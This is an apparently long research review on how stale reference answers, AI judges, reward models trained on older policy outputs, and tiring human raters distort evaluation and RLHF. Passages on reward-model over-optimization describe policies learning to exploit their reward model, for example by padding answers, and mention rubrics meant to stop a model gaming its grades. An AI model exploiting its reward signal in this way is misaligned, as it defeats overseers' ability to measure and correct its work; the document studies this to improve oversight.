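Even those three are approximate. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.5 percent accurate, and a wrong retrieved answer can make an up-to-date reference look outdated. The program could also miss outdated references, because its instructions allowed it to accept information that was not the most recent. The models were also small or old. The largest of the seven open models had 14 billion parameters, and all eight models came out before October 2024. A newer model that knows more current facts, or can search for them, would have correct answers marked wrong more often, up to the full share of outdated references.

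An outdated medical answer key made improved models look worse. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on newer clinical guidelines and tested them on MedGUIDE, an older question set. Guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer go through four to six versions a year, and only 43.8 percent of the lung-cancer questions still had answers that matched the latest version. On these questions, every updated model scored below the model it had started from. On the liver-cancer questions, where most answers had stayed the same, models with the updated training scored higher. A developer who relied only on the lung-cancer score would have discarded the update.

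### AI judges that override the reference answer

A current reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen AI judges follow a reference that contradicts what they know. The study replaced the reference answers to about 3,450 questions from four sets with false ones, in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The study kept only the plausible swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

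GPT-4o then wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the swapped reference. The judges graded both answers against each reference. They were supposed to grade by the reference they were given, so with the swapped reference they should have accepted Bing Russell and rejected Shere Khan.

The table shows the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The accuracy figures average over matching and conflicting answers, and the last two columns show them separately for the swapped references. "Reasoning" marks a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

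| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted matching answers | Rejected conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B (reasoning) | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
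| Qwen-3-30B (reasoning) | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o's 49.8 percent looks like guessing, but it wasn't. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, including 86 percent of the answers that agreed with the reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. Their results support this for models that answer at once, since Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points and the much smaller Qwen-3-4B lost 44. But the problem was much less severe in the larger reasoning models. The larger Qwen lost 14 points, compared with 40 for the smaller one, and GPT-5 lost 2. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer judges are probably at least as good at following a reference.

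Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not have the same effect. It increased GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded a random swap correctly without the reasoning prompt but incorrectly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. A direct instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss on random swaps to 34.1 points.

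In a further test, the researchers used a judge's own wrong answers as the new references, and the loss almost disappeared. This supports the view that conflicting knowledge, rather than confusion about the task, causes the failures.

The small reasoning model made a different mistake from GPT-4o. It accepted 93 percent of the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also 76 percent of those that contradicted it, which were true. If a test set's reference answer is still China, a judge that behaves this way would correctly accept India. The experiment counts this as an error because it measures whether the judge follows the reference, which produces correct grades only when the reference is right. Developers would want a judge to rely on whichever is more up to date, the reference or its own knowledge.

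Artificial swaps are therefore an imperfect substitute for changed facts. Naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy makes the reference false, but when a fact has really changed, the new answer is true and may have been in the judge's training data. Random swaps also produce absurd references. With plausible references, which look more like real changes, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 77.1 percent, compared with 49.8 percent with random ones.

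FreshQA, one of the four sets, labels its questions by how quickly the answers change. Judges followed swapped references more reliably on fast-changing questions, perhaps because they held weaker beliefs about the answers. This helps with questions such as who currently holds an office, but less with facts that stand for decades and then change, such as the status of the Riemann hypothesis. A judge might also have learned the new fact and still favor the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four small open models on facts whose newer version they could produce when the prompt mentioned the date. They still preferred the older version in 4 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the model.

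### Judges that trust an incomplete record

A developer might give the judge a list of what has changed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the documents that define the internet's technical standards. Their publisher keeps an exact index of which document replaced which, and the researchers drew 48 replacements from it. For each one, they asked which document specified a standard on a given date and supplied an answer citing a document that had already been replaced. They showed the judge both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement.

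When the four judges also received a correct line from the index, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the index would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Same record, labeled unverified | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
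|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than with no record, usually approving the outdated citation without comment. They still missed those citations when the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true. Twenty-four cases are too few to rank the judges, but all four also caught fewer outdated citations when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements.

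The warning made three of the judges read the documents again, but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 citations of documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. It had made no such errors when it relied on the record, and 8 when it had no record. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing one against the other.

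These judges followed a record that was wrong, while most of the judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment rejected a reference they had been told to follow. This is possibly because models have firm beliefs about school science but few about whether a particular RFC is still in force. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

Models that answer questions can also rely too much on old documents. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested the questions with and without it. GPT-4o-mini matched current answers more often than reference answers by 4.4 points without the passage, but matched the reference answers more often by 14.9 points with it. Seven of the eight models moved toward the older answers when given the passage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents changed correct answers to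 wrong ones across several models and subjects, and that adding dates to the documents did little to prevent it.

### When the older answer is correct

An overseer can be wrong by relying on an outdated fact or by applying the newest fact to a question about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives examples of both mistakes from German law. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid in form because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on January 1, 2025. A rater who learned the old rule would reject the correct answer that the objection is valid in form.

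In the other example, a police officer stopped a driver in March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving and ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful at the time, but since August 24, 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves. A rater who knows only the current rule would therefore mark the correct answer wrong. This rater already knows the latest law and needs to be told which version was in force on the day of the stop.

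Current models often make the second mistake. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. In half of them, the court had applied an older law because the relevant events happened before the code took effect. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 70 percent when the new code governed the case and below 25 percent when an older law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of errors, weighted by case, came from applying the new code to a case governed by an older law.

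The models correctly identified which version of the law a single provision came from at least 88 percent of the time, but they failed when they had to work out from the facts of a case which version governed it. Although they were answering questions rather than grading answers, an AI judge with the same tendency would reject correct answers about older cases.

A rater who checks only the verdict may also approve answers with flawed reasoning. Prior and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.1, without search access, 115 questions about legal provisions that had changed after its training data ended. It reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the questions, but an AI judge rated its legal reasoning fully correct on none of them. Many of the questions had yes-or-no outcomes, so a model applying the old law could still be right by luck.

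### How fast people's knowledge ages

Nobody appears to have measured how often human raters reject a current answer because they remember an older fact. Studies of changed facts tend to be designed to prevent this error. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), two clinicians graded 300 model answers about revised medical guidelines. They could see the earlier recommendation, the updated evidence and the verified current recommendation. This makes their grades more reliable, but the study can't show how they would have graded from memory.

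The closest direct example is one outdated reference answer in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of current Australian clinical policy. A general practitioner wrote all the reference answers, and based one about acute rheumatic fever on a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced. It is unclear whether the doctor remembered the old rule or just used the old document. A single error can matter on a small test. According to the paper, two wrong reference answers among the questions the leading model was marked correct on would have changed the paper's conclusion.

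A survey of German physicians gives indirect evidence about memory. *Inefficacy of different strategies to improve guideline awareness* tested 2,474 of them in 2005 on guidelines for high blood pressure, and 37.1 percent had adequate knowledge. Almost half of those who had worked in private practice for less than two years did, compared with less than a third of those with more than 15 years in practice. Outdated knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could missing expertise, if the more experienced physicians had never read the guidelines. The survey also compared different physicians at one time rather than following the same ones as they aged.

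Medical evidence changes quickly enough to make outdated knowledge likely. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies on one treatment, to see when new evidence substantially changed their conclusions about benefits or harms. Such evidence already existed for 7 percent of the reviews when they were published, and for 23 percent within two years. Half went out of date in less than 5.5 years. At a steady rate, that means about 12 percent of the remaining reviews go out of date each year.

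Clinical guidelines last about as long. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports an estimate, based on 17 US guidelines, that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. No more than 90 percent were still valid after 3.6 years, so the researchers who made the estimate recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. Three years would be too long to wait in a fast-moving field. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* studied guidelines that their publishers revised continually during the pandemic. Half of the 1,182 recommendations lasted 739 days or less, and the median for recommendations about treatments and other interventions was 354 days.

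These figures suggest that a medical rater who relies on what they learned five years ago will be wrong about a fair number of treatments. They are not error rates for raters, because new evidence may change the size of a benefit without changing the answer to the question a rater sees. Much of what raters judge also changes far more slowly than medicine.

Looking things up helps only if the source is current, as the error in AusClinBench showed. A careful rater might check a medical claim against Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, 63.3 percent of Cochrane's 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions had never been updated. Some of these were recent and others may still be correct, but a rater can't tell which are still correct without searching for newer evidence. For the reviews that had been updated,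 the median time to an update was almost five years.

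## Ratings collected on an earlier version of the model

Old labels can mislead because of distribution shift, even when the raters made no mistakes and the facts haven't changed. As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like the ones the raters judged.

Suppose that in the spring a model answers a common question in 100, 200 or 300 words. Raters find the 100-word answers incomplete and the 300-word answers padded, so they like the 200-word answers best. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the three lengths are worth 0, 2 and 0 points to the raters. The model writes 100 words 50 percent of the time, 200 words 48 percent and 300 words 2 percent. If the developer samples 1,000 pairs of answers, about 480 pairs compare 100 words with 200, 20 compare 100 with 300, and 19 compare 200 with 300. In the other pairs, both answers are the same length.

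Suppose also that the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per extra word. The rule that best fits the raters' choices adds about 1.5 points per 100 words, because in most pairs of unequal length the raters preferred the longer answer. This rule is roughly right for answers of 100 and 200 words, but it gives the highest score to the 300-word answers, which the raters hardly saw.

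The developer now trains the policy against these scores. The table shows the best policy for different values of β, the strength of the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point.

| Policy | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | Average learned score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| β = 1 | 16% | 70% | 13% | 1.45 | 1.41 |
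| β = 0.5 | 3% | 53% | 44% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.25 | under 1% | 6% | 94% | 2.92 | 0.11 |

As β falls, the learned score keeps rising. The true worth of the answers rises at first, because the policy replaces incomplete answers with good ones, and then falls as padded answers become more common. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the spring would not reveal the problem, because it picks the better answer in about 96 percent of the spring pairs that have one. Once the policy writes mostly 300-word answers, nearly all new pairs with a better answer compare a 200-word answer with a 300-word one, and the reward model picks the wrong one.

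Real reward models respond to much more than length. But they too have to extrapolate when training uncovers styles, formats or loopholes that were rare in the labeled data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models became less accurate when prompts and responses differed from those in their training data.

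### Why more of the same labels may not help

Even with a million spring labels instead of a thousand, the developer's best-fitting rule would still add about 1.5 points per 100 words. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With unlimited labels, the reward model approaches the best fit to the raters' choices on the old policy's outputs, but training needs the best fit on the current policy's outputs, and the two usually differ after the first update. Standard RLHF is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data may not lead it to the best policy.

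The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent the raters' true scores. A reward model that could give each length its own score would learn 0, 2 and 0 from enough spring labels, and the shift to longer answers would do no harm. With few labels, even that model might score 300-word answers inaccurately. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences are generally too complex for any reward model to represent exactly. That assumption seems safe, but it doesn't establish how large the error is in practice.

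### Reweighting the old labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one, which reuses the old labels but counts some more than others. Each comparison of outputs A and B gets the weight

(chance that the new policy writes A / chance that the old policy wrote A) × (the same ratio for B).

For the policy with β = 0.5, each of the 19 spring comparisons between 200 and 300 words gets a weight of about 24, so together they count as much as 469 unweighted comparisons. Each of the 480 spring comparisons between 100 and 200 words gets a weight of about 0.06, so together they count as much as 29. A reward model fitted to the weighted labels subtracts about 1.35 points per 100 words, so it correctly scores 200 words higher than 300.

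The reweighted reward model also wrongly prefers 100-word responses to 200-word ones. This matters little at first because the policy now seldom writes responses that short, but it would matter if training pushed the policy far toward them. A reweighted reward model is reliable only near the policy it was weighted for, so Ackermann and colleagues also change the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

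The weights become unreliable when the policies differ greatly. In the example, the new rule depends mostly on 19 labels, and one careless choice among them counts 24 times. The paper's upper limit on the error from having too few labels grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. So if the largest weight grows tenfold, the developer needs about a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the labeled pairs included no 300-word answer, no weighting could supply the missing judgment.

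The weights become extreme for language models, because the chance of a whole response is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely to write each token of a 106-token response, it is about 24,000 times more likely to write the whole response. A pair of such responses would get a weight of roughly 600 million. To control this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.02. This makes training stable, but it is far from the correction the theory justifies.

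A large "gold" reward model took the place of human raters. It labeled about 278,000 pairs, and a smaller reward model learned from those labels. After training, the gold model compared the policy's outputs with reference answers. The table shows how often the policy won, with standard RLHF and after two rounds of reweighting. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and the summaries are of Reddit posts.

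| Task and policy | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several training runs. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor result for standard RLHF, since a simpler method without a separate reward model reached 64.8 percent. The method required a modest amount of extra computation, with training taking 653 minutes instead of 549. It also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4 percent against 57.0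 for standard RLHF.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the changed penalty rather than the weights. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6 percent of the time and the full method won 71.7 percent. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the penalty gave 67.5 percent, about two thirds of the gain. Lowering β also improved standard RLHF, but didn't match the full method. The experiments support the whole procedure better than they support reweighting alone.

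The developer must also know how likely the old model was to write each labeled response. This is easy to find out when the old model is the developer's own, but not when the labels were bought from elsewhere or collected on a competitor's model.

Reweighting has a more serious limit when facts change. The full formula for the weight includes the chance that raters prefer A to B, which cancels out because it is assumed to be the same for both policies. Suppose that in the spring of 2026, 1 percent of a model's answers said that someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the rest called it open. Raters correctly rejected the reports of a proof. By December, someone has proved it, and half of the new policy's answers correctly report the proof. Reweighting would give each of the old rejections a weight of about 25, even though they are now wrong.

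### Adapting to outputs that nobody has labeled

A reward model can also learn from new outputs that no one has labeled. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on labeled examples from one domain, such as English, and unlabeled examples from another, such as Korean. One part of the model, the critic, learns to identify an example's domain from the model's internal representations, which are trained to make this as hard as possible. Another part learns the raters' preferences from the labeled examples. If the model represents the two domains similarly, preferences learned in one should carry over to the other.

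The method, DIAL, worked well across languages. A reward model trained only on English labels matched people's preferences on Korean, Thai and Chinese text 62.1 percent of the time. DIAL raised this to 66.1 percent, about as good as training on labels in those languages. But it worked much less well when the reward model was trained on short fragments of arguments and then scored long student essays. DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while training on labeled essays reached 0.855.

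A plausible reason is that a translation keeps most of what made an answer good, whereas a long essay can succeed or fail in ways that a fragment can't. Wu and Choudhury tested changes of language, style and difficulty, but not changes in a policy during training. A developer could apply the method to a changing policy by treating the spring outputs as the labeled domain and the current outputs as the unlabeled one. Unlike reweighting, this wouldn't require the old model's probabilities. But if the main difference is that the new outputs are padded, a model that learns to ignore the difference between old and new may also learn to ignore padding.

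### Collecting new labels as the model changes

Developers have long dealt with the shift by collecting new ratings. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stanford lecture slides that discuss Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, recommend collecting new human preferences each time the model improves, because otherwise the reward model gets worse as the outputs shift.

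A developer who has new labels must decide what to do with the old ones, whether to keep using earlier reward models, and whether to continue training the latest policy or start again from the original. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options. In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in place of a human rater. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on these choices had 70 or 160 million. The researchers repeated most experiments eight times.

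| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or all labels | Keeping all labels worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, average or lowest score from all rounds, or a merged model | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | Original model, latest policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

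After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made its true score collapse below zero. The policy started again from the original model each round, and by the fourth its true score stayed positive even at that distance, whichever labels the researchers used. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the simulated rater's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every option.

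Keeping all labels gave the reward model in the fourth round 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the value of old labels from the value of having more labels. It shows that labels on earlier outputs can still be useful when combined with new ones. A comparison that taught the reward model to penalize a crude mistake still helps prevent that mistake from returning.

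Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable option. If a policy had already learned to exploit the reward model, later rounds often failed to correct it. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point worked better, but it didn't fix the worst cases. These results seem to conflict with the reweighting experiments, where Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy and got good results. One likely explanation is that Wolf and colleagues' policies moved much further from the original before new labels arrived. They used a β of 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in most of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

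Keeping every label, their best option, would be risky where facts have changed. The developer would keep labels from the spring that rejected claims of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, when those claims were still false. If those labels outnumber the new ones, the reward model will still give a higher score to the answer that calls the hypothesis open. Before combining the rounds, the developer would need to find the labels on changed facts and correct or remove them.

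### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders know little about how often the leading companies now renew their human labels. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels. A ready-made reward model has the distribution-shift problem from the start because it was trained on other models' outputs.

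Some developers now update an AI judge during training. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that grades its own answers to open-ended requests. Kimi K2 writes several answers, and a version of the same model, the critic, compares them in pairs against written rubrics. Some of the rubrics come from human annotators, and others are meant to prevent the model from gaming its grades. Kimi K2 also practices on tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass tests. The developers keep updating the critic with Kimi K2's latest outputs on these tasks and their results.

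Training the critic on the current policy's attempts at checkable tasks, with their pass or fail results, keeps it familiar with that policy's outputs without new human labels. The method assumes that skill at judging these tasks carries over to others, such as creative writing. It doesn't update the critic's knowledge of the world, because the critic can't learn from programming test results which country is now the most populous.

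Two papers from 2026 follow a similar idea. *No More Stale Feedback* trains a critic alongside an AI agent and lets the agent revise its work after reading the critic's comments. Revising with comments increased reward more than simply trying again did, and the relative advantage was greater late in training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* updates the reward model using the current policy's outputs and the reward model's own scores for them, with no new human labels. This can help a reward model apply what it has learned to new outputs, but it can't reveal a preference that was absent from the labels.

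A developer who has updated a reward model may also want to know the effect before paying for another training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the difference between the old and new reward models' scores on samples from the current policy to estimate how much each behavior will change. In the invented example, the method would predict shorter answers after a change from plus 1.5 to minus 1.35 points per 100 words.

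Papers on asynchronous reinforcement learning, such as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* by Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), use "staleness" for a different problem, in which one copy of the policy generates outputs while another copy is several updates ahead.

### Fresh labels from the same raters

New labels on current outputs correct distribution shift, but they don't give raters any new knowledge. Suppose the developer from the Riemann example discards the spring labels and hires raters again in December. The raters now see many pairs in which one answer reports the proof and the other calls the hypothesis open. A rater who missed the news will choose the second answer every time, so the labels will be wrong even though they were collected on the current model's outputs. If the spring model had never reported a proof, the raters' outdated belief would not have affected any comparison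 before December, and the new labels would introduce the mistake.

The experiments on reweighting and repeated collection can't measure this problem. They used simulated raters that never changed and whose judgments counted as correct by definition, whatever the policy wrote. This is a sensible way to isolate distribution shift, but it leaves out ignorance, fatigue and whatever else makes real raters fallible. In the human study by Wen and colleagues, raters judged the newly trained model's outputs directly, so distribution shift can't explain why they approved more wrong outputs after RLHF. Time pressure and missing expertise are more likely causes than outdated knowledge.

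A developer can tell the two problems apart by asking experts to judge a small sample of current outputs and comparing their choices with those of the reward model and the ordinary raters. If the raters agree with the experts but the reward model doesn't, new labels from the same raters should help. If the raters disagree with the experts, new labels would only repeat the raters' mistakes.

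## Raters whose reliability changes over time

When experts check a sample of ratings, they learn how well the raters judged at that time, but the raters' reliability can change afterwards. Raters may tire during a session, apply a different standard as a project goes on, or lose a skill they no longer practice. A rater's skill can also stay the same while the model improves, until the rater is no longer good enough to judge it. A break may help a tired rater, but it won't help a rater who lacks the skill to judge the improved model.

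| Change | Time it takes | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or inattention | Minutes to hours | Accuracy of image annotators and radiologists, with conflicting results |
| A shift in standard | Hours to months | Readiness to order further tests in breast screening; repeated judgments of hate speech |
| Loss of skill | Months to years | Doctors' performance without AI after they had worked with it |
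| A better model and the same rater | From one model to the next | Scores of experts and models on the same kind of test |

None of these studies was designed to measure outdated knowledge. Lost skill is closer to missing expertise than to outdated knowledge, except that the overseer once had the skill.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article from July 2026, gives figures that illustrate the last row. Experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. GPT-4 scored 39 percent in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94 percent. An expert whose knowledge hasn't changed since 2023 may now be wrong in most disagreements with the leading model, like the unchanging rater in the first section's table.

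### Accuracy over a working day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looks for fatigue in the records of 2,571 crowd workers. Each had sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, and the average accuracy was 94.9 percent. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the last 100. Nine of them had passed the attention checks hidden in the task. Harder photographs don't explain the falls, because other workers labeled the same ones accurately.

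Still, nine workers are only 0.35 percent of the total, and some of the largest drops among thousands of records will be due to chance. On a task this easy, large drops seem rare among people who are paying attention.

Mou and colleagues' second example is a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. It recovered to 81.39 percent by mid-afternoon, then fell to 73.95 percent in the late afternoon. The radiologists' ability to find cancers did not change significantly. If clearing a mammogram is like approving a model's output, they rejected more correct outputs in the late morning but did not clearly approve more wrong ones. The analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience, which suggests that different people may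 have read at different hours, so the figures don't necessarily show the same people getting worse.

Both examples concern changes within hours, not outdated knowledge.

A much larger study found that experts became more accurate as they worked. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England's screening program. The experts recalled 4.66 percent of women for further tests at the start of a session, but only 3.24 percent by the 200th woman since their last break. They found the same share of cancers throughout, within the margin of error, so they were raising fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

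In part of the study, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the decline. Several differences may explain the contrast with the workshop. A third of the workshop's cases had cancer, compared with about 1 percent in the clinics. The workshop's results were also broken down by time of day, not time since a break, and no patient's health depended on the readings.

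Taylor Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' standard changed. An expert may still tell cancer from healthy tissue just as well but need stronger signs before recalling someone. The harm this does depends on what the standard was at the start. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings from Norway's screening program. False alarms fell by about 19 percent over the first 100 cases in a batch, but the number of cancers found also fell, by about 5 percent.

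A similar shift would affect some ratings of AI outputs more than others. If a rater who approves or rejects single answers becomes more lenient, later answers will seem better than earlier ones. The shift should affect preference labels less, because a rater who is more lenient toward both answers in a pair may still prefer the same one.

The same rater can also judge differently from one session to the next, as annotators did in a hate-speech labeling study cited by Mou and colleagues. Suppose a rater calls a joke hateful in March and acceptable in May. They may have been careless once, changed their mind, or noticed that the community now uses a word differently. The two labels alone don't show which explanation is right, and only the last involves outdated knowledge.

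### When to stop deferring to the expert

A system that "learns to defer" decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert as equally reliable at all times. Mou and colleagues let the expert's reliability vary, so the system should defer at time t only if

expert's chance of being right on this case at time t ≥ model's chance of being right on this case.

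Suppose an AI judge grades answers and can pass them to a human rater, who tires over the morning and is right 88 percent of the time at 9 a.m. but 76 percent at noon. The AI judge's reliability doesn't depend on the time of day, but it varies from answer to answer.

| AI judge's chance of being right | At 9 a.m. (rater: 88%) | At noon (rater: 76%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ask the rater | Ask the rater |
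| 80% | Ask the rater | Use the AI judge |
| 95% | Use the AI judge | Use the AI judge |

The decision changes only in the middle row. A system that used only the rater's average accuracy, 82 percent, would always ask the rater about these answers and be right 82 percent of the time. A system that follows the rule is right 88 percent of the time in the morning and 80 percent at noon, or 84 percent overall. Tracking changes in the rater's accuracy helps only if that accuracy crosses the AI judge's.

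To learn the rule, the system treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards it for choosing the correct label, and also for choosing "defer" whenever the expert was right. If e is the expert's current chance of being right, the best-trained system divides its confidence as follows:

confidence in "defer" = e / (1 + e)

confidence in a label = (chance that the label is correct) / (1 + e).

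For the middle row of the table, this gives 47 percent for "defer" and 43 percent for the AI judge's preferred verdict at 9 a.m. At noon, "defer" is at 43 percent and the preferred verdict is at 45 percent, so the system stops asking the rater.

The system needs a way to track e. One version learns a separate tendency to defer for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert was right when last checked.

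Mou and colleagues tested both versions mostly with simulated experts, because training requires an expert's answer to every example and existing datasets don't have all those answers. For the photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy changed over time in the same way as that of three real workers during their sessions. For tweets that might contain hate speech, it followed three invented curves. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system with a conventional deferral rule and with the recurrent version.

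| Simulated expert | Conventional rule | Time-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: sharp decline late in the session | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Photographs: temporary lapse | 91.51% | 93.66% |
| Photographs: improvement, then decline | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| Tweets: steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Tweets: warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Tweets: improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

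The largest gain came in the simulation of a worker who had failed the attention checks. In a replay of the three workers' real answers, accuracy also rose, by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be chance. But the curves used in training came from those same answers, so the system had in effect learned in advance when each worker would lapse. A worker who loses concentration around the 100th photograph one day may not do so the next.

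A third test, on chest X-rays, simulated the daily and weekly ups and downs in trainee radiologists' work. Realistic drift was too small to change the decision to defer, so the researchers exaggerated it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50 to 100 percent. The average AUROC, the chance that the system ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, then rose from 0.792 to 0.836. This shows that the method can follow a very unreliable expert, but a fixed rule may be good enough for ordinary tiredness.

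To detect an unexpected change, the system needs someone to check the cases it deferred to the expert, because it gets no other feedback on whether the expert was right. With the three photograph experts, withholding this feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system already had a model of the usual pattern. Feedback helped more, adding between 0.20 and 0.58 points, when the expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five photographs. Even with feedback, the system's advantage over the conventional rule shrank, in one case from 0.90 to 0.15 points.

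Late feedback did more harm than inaccurate feedback. For the worker with the sharp decline, delivering the results only every ten photographs cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while recording 30 percent of the results wrongly cut it to 0.27. A system that has stopped deferring to the expert gets no feedback, so it can't tell when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer to check.

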